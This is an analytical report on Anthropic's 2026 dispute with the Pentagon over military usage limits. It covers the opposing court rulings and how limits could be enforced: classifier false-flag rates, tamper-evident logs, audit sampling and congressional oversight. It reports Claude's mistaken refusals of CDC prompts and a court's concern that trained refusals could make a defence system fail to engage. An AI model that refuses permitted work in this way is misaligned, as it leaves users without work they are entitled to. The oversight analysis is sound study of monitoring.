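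Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021, reportedly goes further. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms. Google has maintained that Israeli ministries agree to follow its acceptable use policy. Both could be true, since a customer can agree to follow a policy while the supplier gives up the right to suspend service for violations. Microsoft was not a Nimbus supplier, so these terms did not prevent it from disabling services to Unit 8200.

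American policy has since moved in a similar direction. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, targeting companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, which do not explicitly mention usage restrictions.

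The memorandum could be a bigger problem for OpenAI's safeguards than for a written limit like Anthropic's. A classifier that refuses a soldier's request could count as blocking the system, and a stricter classifier might need the government's approval. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack. A written limit alone doesn't let the developer block anything, although it would still conflict with Hegseth's January order.

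## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop its usage limits?

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. It had already given up most of its other restrictions when Defense Secretary Hegseth set a deadline in February 2026. Within a week of that deadline, he excluded the company from defence work. Two federal courts reviewed the government's measures and reached opposite results, but neither ordered the Pentagon to respect the limits.

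### The talks and the ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with a plan to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic has since dated this demand to September. The Pentagon therefore asked for these terms months before Hegseth's January memorandum required them in every AI contract.

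Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage policy for military users, keeping only the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses about the two remaining bans. Amodei wrote on 15 January that Anthropic based its proposals on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. The California court found these private exchanges consistently respectful. Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

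The two men met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

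Judge Rita Lin later found these threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. They conflict less than she found, since a product can be essential and also risky if its supplier might withhold it. But compelling Anthropic would have left it training the Pentagon's models, which makes little sense if Hegseth really feared the company would sabotage them.

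### The ban and the war in Iran

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

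Hegseth then barred companies that do business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because its cloud business serves both. Just Security argued that the law gave Hegseth no such power, since Congress had written it to protect the most sensitive military systems. The government later conceded that the order had no statutory basis.

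Government lawyers described the formal designation much more narrowly in the California case. They said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But many organisations had already reacted to the broader announcements. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the federal housing finance regulator stopped using it. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

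The Pentagon already had a replacement for at least some of the work. OpenAI announced its classified agreement within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused both parties to the agreement of lying about them. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal was a serious threat in February, when Claude was the only large language model on those networks, but each new agreement weakened it.

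US operations against Iran began on 28 February, the day after the President's order. The military's use of Claude within Maven during the war did not break that order, because the Pentagon was still in its six-month transition period.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days of 5 March, or by 1 September. The department missed that deadline by about a month, judging by its own announcement of 5 October, though accounts differ on when Maven switched to other models.

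Anthropic's existing usage policy presumably still applied during the transition. If so, the Pentagon used Claude in the first months of the war under the two limits it had called unacceptable. The limits evidently did not prevent the Pentagon's work with Claude at that time, although officials could reply that they were worried about future operations. Anthropic pointed out in court that the government was treating Claude as a threat while requiring the company to keep supplying it. Those positions are not necessarily contradictory, because removing a risky product from many systems takes time.

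The transition period also shows that termination would have been a weak sanction. If Anthropic had discovered a forbidden use in March and tried to withdraw at once, it would have risked the prosecution Trump had threatened. Amodei had already offered to help with the move to another supplier, so the company never tested that threat.

### How Anthropic won in California

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. Challenges to an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The other law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, has no such rule, and Anthropic (2026) said in its Washington petition that it was contesting the designation under that law in a district court.

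On 26 March, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from carrying out the measures at issue in the California case. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August, she granted summary judgment, deciding most of the case in Anthropic's favour without a trial.

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Congress passed the law because it feared malicious code and counterfeit parts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to leave if the Pentagon could not accept them. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about contract terms.

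The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards meant to prevent hasty designations. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. The law also requires the secretary to explain to Congress why less intrusive measures would not work, and Hegseth gave no explanation in his letters. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

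Lin's finding of retaliation is the most important one for other developers. The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing people for protected speech, and she treated Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms as protected. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to treat it as a greater risk.

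The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a security concern. She also noted the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. Hegseth had offered to accept a signed contract, which would not have reassured officials who really feared this.

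But Hegseth's ultimatum also supports the government's case. He threatened the designation before Amodei publicly refused, and he explicitly tied it to the contract term. It therefore seems likely that he would have taken some action against a company that refused quietly. It is much less clear that he would have tried to cut that company off from every military contractor.

Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first. The main danger cited in Michael's memo, that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, was based on a technical mistake that Anthropic could easily have corrected. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no final action.

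### How Anthropic lost in Washington

Anthropic first asked the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to pause the exclusion. The court refused on 8 April, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, but agreed to hear the case quickly. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

Section 4713 is worded more broadly than § 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate its function. Anthropic argued that the whole list concerned malicious conduct, but Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

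On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse a task. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode. The court pointed to tasks Claude had refused for government users and to the dispute over an overseas operation, and concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as intended.

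Katsas also wrote that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract limits through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes this passage. If a missile defence does not fire, the soldiers under attack are in the same danger whether Anthropic acted from principle or malice.

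The government also had a reason to do more than end its own contract. Other contractors used Claude in their products, so it could have remained in military systems after Anthropic left. Lin answered that Michael never raised this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already addressed risky subcontractors. Still, a department that had lost confidence in a model would reasonably want it out of those products too.

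The evidence that Claude would fail in combat was weak. The commercial version of Claude had produced the refusals at the CDC, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question. The government had also dropped its claim about interference after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that, for the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

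The same reasoning could apply to any developer, since OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models and so also "arrange" what the models will do. The statute still requires the head of an agency to determine that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. For example, the Pentagon could have required Anthropic to disclose every trained restriction and tested Claude on the tasks that most worried officials. These two conditions are the main protection against misuse of the statute, but courts tend to defer to officials on national security.

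Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Krumins and Ligon write in their case summary that she argued Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk, but the passages MeriTalk quotes show that she argued the opposite.

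### Can both rulings be right?

The courts interpreted different laws, which explains much of the disagreement. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered, besides sabotage and malicious functions | "Otherwise subvert" a system | Extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
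| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the notice to Anthropic adequate? | No | Yes |
| Result | The designation, the President's order and the ban on dealing with Anthropic were unlawful | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin judged a wider set of measures, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity, both announced in hostile posts. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713. A court could reasonably find a public campaign retaliatory and a narrower exclusion lawful. But Hegseth made both formal determinations on the same day and in the same dispute, so it would be odd if his motives for them were entirely different.

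The courts also considered different speech. In the summary of its ruling, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had not excluded Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin focused on Anthropic's public explanation of why it was refusing the Pentagon's terms. That speech is difficult to separate from the refusal itself, because a company can hardly refuse a powerful customer in public without explaining why.

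In urgent cases, § 4713 lets an agency act before hearing from the supplier. The majority found that the Pentagon had informed Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to reply. According to the rehearing petition, the majority also considered any procedural failings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That prediction is plausible, since the government defended the exclusion even after dropping its claim about remote interference. But excusing the failings for that reason rewards officials for making up their minds in advance, which a hearing is supposed to prevent.

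### What the rulings decide about a developer's limits

A developer can still refuse to sell its model for certain uses, and neither court suggested that Anthropic had broken the law by refusing. The Pentagon can respond by buying another model. Anthropic had accepted this from the start, and Lin's rulings explicitly protected that choice.

The rulings also affect what a developer risks by refusing. Lin's judgment protects a developer's other business by barring the government from using § 3252 or a federal ban to punish it for criticism. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude the developer from the department's systems and its contractors' defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and the companies that use its models.

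The appeals court did not clearly decide what would happen if a limit existed only in a contract. A developer could promise not to train the model to enforce the limit and let the Pentagon test each version for hidden refusals. This would weaken the argument that the developer was manipulating the product. But the majority was also worried about what Anthropic was willing to do, and the Pentagon might not believe the promise. The limit would depend entirely on the Pentagon's good faith.

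Neither case was about whether the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the courts did not decide whether particular uses would be lawful or would breach Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also did not ask for access to the Pentagon's logs. Winning both cases would at most have restored its position before 27 February, so it still could not have seen an analyst's list of protesters.

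### Where the case stood in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same panel or with the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) summarised Anthropic's argument that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic also repeated its claims about retaliation and inadequate notice.

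Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept because the majority's definition could cover every company that trains a model for the Pentagon.

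In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but it is hard to estimate the odds without knowing how many similar requests it refused.

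The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore remained in force, although the Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the government from buying Anthropic's products. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself suspend the exclusion. If Anthropic won, the Pentagon would have to lift the exclusion, but it could still decline to buy Claude with the two limits.

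## What else could enforce limits on military use?

Where neither the developer nor a court enforces a limit on military use, other safeguards could help. Software can refuse or flag a forbidden request, an auditor can check the records afterwards, and Congress can demand answers. But only public bodies can compel the Pentagon to act, and the reporting duties Congress has imposed so far mostly concern autonomous weapons, so surveillance gets less scrutiny.

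### How accurate can a classifier be?

Trained refusals and classifiers must rely mainly on the text of a request. For the analyst's list, that text may not show who the people on it are or what the analyst's office is legally allowed to collect.

Even when the text of a request reveals a forbidden use, most flags will be false if forbidden requests are rare. For example, users on a classified network might send 200,000 requests a day, 20 of them forbidden. A classifier that catches 90% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones would flag 18 forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones, so only about 1.8% of its flags would be correct. At six minutes a flag, as in the earlier staffing example, reviewers would spend about 100 hours a day to find those 18 requests.

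Most of this classifier's flags would be wrong because forbidden requests are rare, not because the classifier is bad. Only one request in 10,000 is forbidden, so even a small error rate on the rest produces far more flags than the forbidden requests do. The table shows the results for the same 200,000 requests under other assumptions.

| Assumed classifier | Forbidden requests caught, out of 20 | Permitted requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
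|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Less sensitive: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 12 | 100 | 11% |
| First classifier plus a second check, which keeps 90% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| Forbidden requests look ordinary: catches 10%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The calculated benefit of the second check depends on it making different mistakes from the first, but two programs that read the same text will probably miss many of the same requests. The last row is closest to the analyst's list, and adjusting the threshold wouldn't help much there because the classifier lacks the relevant facts.

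A developer could give the classifier some of those facts by having users state the purpose and legal authority for each task, for example by entering the number of the order that authorised the collection. The classifier could then flag a task that cites a foreign intelligence order but contains a list of addresses in Ohio. Users could lie, but investigators would then have a record of the false statement, with the user's name and the date. The Pentagon would have to accept the extra paperwork, and whoever controlled the classifier would still decide what to do about the flags. Who that is varies with the arrangement.

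### What a wrong refusal costs

Government lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's 2025 refusal of prompts from the CDC. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not identify the prompts, but a public health agency presumably asks about dangerous pathogens more often than most customers. A restriction that rarely affects other users could therefore interfere with the CDC's main work.

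Anthropic had to find a way to let the agency use the model "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", which meant treating the same prompt differently depending on who sent it. In an email that the court quoted, the company described the problem as "now almost resolved", so the fix apparently took some time, even though the customer was cooperative and the model was commercial. A fix would probably take longer on a classified network, because the Pentagon would have to report the refusals and might not be able to share the prompts.

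False alarms could affect some offices far more than the average rate suggests. In the first row of the table, the classifier wrongly flags one permitted request in 200. If it also blocked what it flagged, an office that sent 500 requests a day would lose two or three, which it could rephrase. But false alarms are likely to come disproportionately from the offices whose lawful work most resembles the forbidden kind. If all 1,000 daily false alarms came from one foreign intelligence centre that sent 10,000 requests a day, a tenth of its requests would fail. Its commander would reasonably want a different model, regardless of what OpenAI's contract actually requires on "minimal refusal rates".

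For surveillance, flagging a doubtful request therefore makes more sense than blocking it. A flag does not interrupt lawful work, but it is useful only if someone with the authority to investigate reads it.

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. When it announced its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI said it was "confident that this cannot happen", and also cited its safety stack, the contract and existing law.

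The argument about location is weak by itself, because the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on the location of the computer that selects targets. A drone could circle over a road for half an hour and send a picture to a cloud data centre every few seconds. A model running there could pick out a vehicle and send back its position, and simple software on the drone could follow the vehicle and fire without anyone having approved the target.

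Delay limits what the cloud model could do in this design. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 40 metres in three seconds, so an answer that took three seconds would be too old for aiming. But the model only has to choose the vehicle. Tracking software, which needs far less computing power, can then follow it and handle the aiming.

OpenAI's argument is stronger against an enemy that can jam radio signals, because jamming would cut the drone off from the model that supplies its targets. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require testing against jamming, false signals and disrupted communications before the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon. A designer who expected such conditions would want the model on board the drone. Against a militia with little electronic equipment,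 the radio link might hold well enough, as it does for the remotely piloted drones that the US already flies. The drone would also need a connection to the secret network where the model runs, but the government decides whether to approve that connection.

A cloud model could also help build a weapon that then runs without it. For example, it could label thousands of drone images, and engineers could use the labels to train a much smaller model that fits on the drone. Fully autonomous drones do not need a large language model on board. The Intercept cites an August 2026 *New York Times* report on such drones, guided by machine learning software running on Nvidia chips.

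OpenAI's contract requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" for any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The parties would have had little reason to require tests for autonomous uses if they were sure that cloud deployment made such uses impossible, although the sentence may simply repeat the directive.

Keeping the model in the cloud still helps, because every picture from the drone would pass through a system where a classifier could examine it. A steady stream of images at fixed intervals would also look unusual to anyone who could see the traffic. OpenAI could not monitor a copy on the drone this way. But cloud deployment does not stop a model from helping to identify targets for an officer to approve, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign.

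### Records that nobody can quietly change

An investigation needs a record of the requests and answers that the people under investigation cannot edit undetected. A tamper-evident log makes editing visible. When software saves an entry, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of the entry and the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later changes entry 400, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The operator could hide the change by recalculating all of those hashes, unless an outsider already had a copy of the latest one.

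That outsider could be the developer. Every evening, the Pentagon could send Anthropic a hash of that day's log, a string of characters from which nobody can practically reconstruct the requests. Security officials would still have to approve the transfer. An inspector who opened the log a year later could compare it with Anthropic's hashes to see whether anybody had rewritten it.

Software companies have used such logs for many years, and an integrator could add one to an existing record, such as Claude Gov's risk scores. An auditor could use the log to prove that somebody altered or deleted an entry, but not that a request was forbidden. The log also misses requests that the software never recorded, though comparing it with the bills could reveal some of these. If the government paid for 200,000 requests and the log contained 190,000, the auditor would know to ask about the other 10,000.

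Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would require the Pentagon to keep data on how a system selected its targets, the logic behind the decision, and what the human operators did, in enough detail for a review after an attack. In the earlier example of 300 targets approved in an hour, the records would show that the officer spent 12 seconds on each. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and because the records are meant for reviews of attacks, they probably would not include an analyst's search for protesters.

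### Summaries that reveal no secrets

The Pentagon could also publish an unclassified summary of how people use a model, or give one to the developer. It might state that users made 4,100 requests in a quarter to map the contacts of named people, and that officials reviewed 38 of these and found two violations. The totals the Pentagon has published for its unclassified portal show how much people use the models, but not for what purpose.

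Even totals from a secret network can reveal sensitive information. An enemy who saw a sudden rise in requests about one region might anticipate an operation. Officials could delay the figures by six months, round them, and leave out small numbers that might point to a single unit. But leaving out small numbers could also hide forbidden uses. If the 20 forbidden requests a day came evenly from 40 commands, each command would have about 15 a month, and a rule that left out every monthly number below 20 would hide them all.

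A summary would work better for finding a large programme, such as a command whose contact-mapping requests grew tenfold in a year. The Pentagon would choose the categories and count the requests, so readers would also have to trust its figures unless an auditor could check them against the underlying log.

### How many requests would an auditor have to read?

A cleared auditor who works for neither the developer nor the unit under review could check whether the military follows the limits. The developer and the Pentagon would agree on the rules, the government would grant the auditor a need to know, and the developer would receive only an unclassified verdict, such as "one breach found, corrected". The auditor could then investigate the analyst's list without making a company the judge of a military operation, which was the Pentagon's main objection to developer supervision. This arrangement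 is best treated as a proposal for contracts on military use of commercial models, although the redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract could contain something like it.

Sampling would be the auditor's main difficulty. If 20 of the day's 200,000 requests were forbidden and the auditor read 1,000 at random, the auditor would have only a 10% chance of finding any of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read nearly 28,000. Although 98% of the classifier's flags are wrong, the auditor could get the same 95% chance by reading about 155 of the 1,018 flagged requests.

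This works only for requests that the classifier can recognise. For requests that look ordinary, a random sample is still useful if the forbidden programme is large. If the programme accounted for 1% of all requests, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of its requests, and the auditor could ask the unit to explain each one.

Whoever hired the auditor would also influence the result. An auditor that depended on the Pentagon for its next contract would have a reason to be lenient, and so would one paid by the developer, which wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that independent assessments of the risks from AI companies would serve the public better. By the same reasoning, the auditor should answer to a public body such as Congress.

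### Testing by the Pentagon

The Pentagon's tests of each new model can reveal unreliable answers and mistaken refusals, but they can't show whether a unit will later use a reliable model for something unlawful.

Outsiders know little about how thorough the tests are. Shortly after the Pentagon signed its July 2025 agreements with four developers, a reporter asked its AI office how it had checked that the models were safe. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that an official replied that the office was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to answer further questions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the office could have described its testing in general terms, as he used to do, without revealing anything sensitive.

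Shanahan also wanted to know whether the developers had shared their models' weights, because with them the government could do much more than send prompts and read the answers. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights." The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov by then, so the official may have meant that testers could run the model but not examine its internal workings.

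The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has been losing capacity. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the department had cut the office's size in half. Arms Control Today reported that the Pentagon asked for two-thirds less money for the office for fiscal 2027.

Kelly's bill would give this office much more to do. Its director would have to certify every autonomous weapon that can attack without human supervision, and test it again after each significant software update. If ten such weapons each received a new model every quarter, they would need 40 rounds of testing a year. The office could fall behind, and the Pentagon would then have to delay the updates or ask Congress for an exception.

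Congress has already ordered broader assessments of the Pentagon's AI models, but they are a long way off. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026 gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. The second deadline is more than three years after Claude reached classified networks. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a targeting tool for a small headquarters might not qualify. *The NDAA* points out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

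Defense Secretary Hegseth's priorities also make strict testing less likely. He wrote in his January 2026 memorandum, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An officer who reads that sentence will hesitate to delay a model for more tests.

### Lawyers, operators and the inspector general

Military lawyers review new weapons and advise on operations. They can ask about the purpose of a use and the legal authority for it, which a classifier cannot detect, and a commander who ignores them takes a personal risk. But they check whether a use is lawful, not whether it complies with a developer's policy, and they can object only to uses they know about.

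Operators may notice problems first. Under Kelly's bill, they could report concerns "without fear of reprisal", but only about a system's reliability or how it presents information to them. The bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report near misses. The Pentagon would have to record each case in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. These records would help find faults in the technology. But if a commander told an analyst to track protesters and the model did so correctly, the repository might not include the case, because the system would have worked as intended.

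The Pentagon's inspector general comes closest to the cleared auditor described above. The office can demand the department's records, employs investigators with clearances and does not need a developer's consent. It could interview the analyst and compare a log with the legal authority for a search. However, the law lets the secretary of defence stop an audit or investigation to protect national security, although Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. An investigation usually begins with a complaint or a suspicion, so it depends on somebody noticing the use.

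### What Congress has been told

In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no information about its AI contracts. Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had announced the agreements of 1 May "while providing virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". She noted that the only evidence of success it had cited was how many employees used AI and how many prompts they had sent. She had already raised the subject in March.

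Her letter contained ten questions, with answers due by 20 July. She asked for the full text of the contracts with all eight companies and an explanation of any differences between them. She asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, how the Pentagon checked the accuracy of targets that AI generated, and how it decided what counted as an "appropriate" level of human judgment. She also asked whether the Pentagon used AI to analyse bulk data about Americans or to choose Americans to watch, and whether the contracts allowed incidental surveillance of people who were not targets.

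Warren, a member of a committee that oversees the Pentagon, was still asking these basic questions two months after the announcement. Committee leaders may have learned more in classified briefings. Warren asked for unclassified answers as far as practicable, so that Congress could use them to write laws. A senator acting alone cannot compel a reply, and Warren's party, then in the minority, did not control the committee's subpoenas.

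Basumallik and colleagues describe a series of duties concerning autonomous weapons that Congress has written into the annual defence acts, so it does not have to rely on letters.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must give Congress | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to the weapons directive | How the armed forces apply the directive |
| Fiscal 2025 | Yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Software that only proposes targets to an officer |
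| Fiscal 2026 | Written notice within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, with the reason and expected duration | A new notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. If the Pentagon updated the directive in 2026, as the White House had ordered, it also had to brief the defence committees within a month, whether or not it published the new text. None of these three duties covers surveillance, so they would not apply to an analyst's search of purchased location data.

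### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in its draft of the next defence act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would require human supervision and records of target selection, write the directive's review process into law, create an incident repository and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, Arms Control Today reported. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals.

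The House draft is less prescriptive. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. The two drafts would work well together, because an investigator could use the Senate's records to reconstruct how a system chose a target and the House's procedures to find the officer responsible. The Senate draft does not directly address the directive's waivers, so it's unclear whether the Pentagon could still use them.

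Congress could put limits on military use into law. An inspector general might treat a violation of a developer's usage policy as a commercial dispute, but would have to take a violation of the law seriously. The Pentagon also could not avoid the law by changing suppliers. Congress would have to agree on the wording, though, and the Senate draft keeps the directive's vague standard of "appropriate" human judgment.

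Congress had not agreed on a final text as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The main disputes were about subjects other than AI. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the size of the defence budget first, followed by the response to possible new military action against Iran. The AI provisions could therefore fail even if few members objected to them.

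The Pentagon is working to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Support for the command in the defence bill looked uncertain in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the Pentagon goes ahead and the bill fails, the US could have a command for autonomous warfare before it has a law requiring records of how autonomous weapons select their targets.

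### Oversight after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control of the committees on 3 January 2027. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith to chair its House counterpart, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed co-wrote the bill on which the Senate committee based its AI rules, so he already knows what he wants the Pentagon to record. Democrats have promised close oversight of the department's contracts. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and allied groups also plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. With a majority, Democrats could try to compel answers to questions like Warren's, though the administration might resist in court.

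Late in 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If a committee asked OpenAI for its unredacted contract, administration officials would learn of the request and could object before the company handed anything over.

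Even a fully cooperative developer might be unable to tell Congress what an analyst did with a list of names. To find out, a committee would have to get the log from the government or its contractors.
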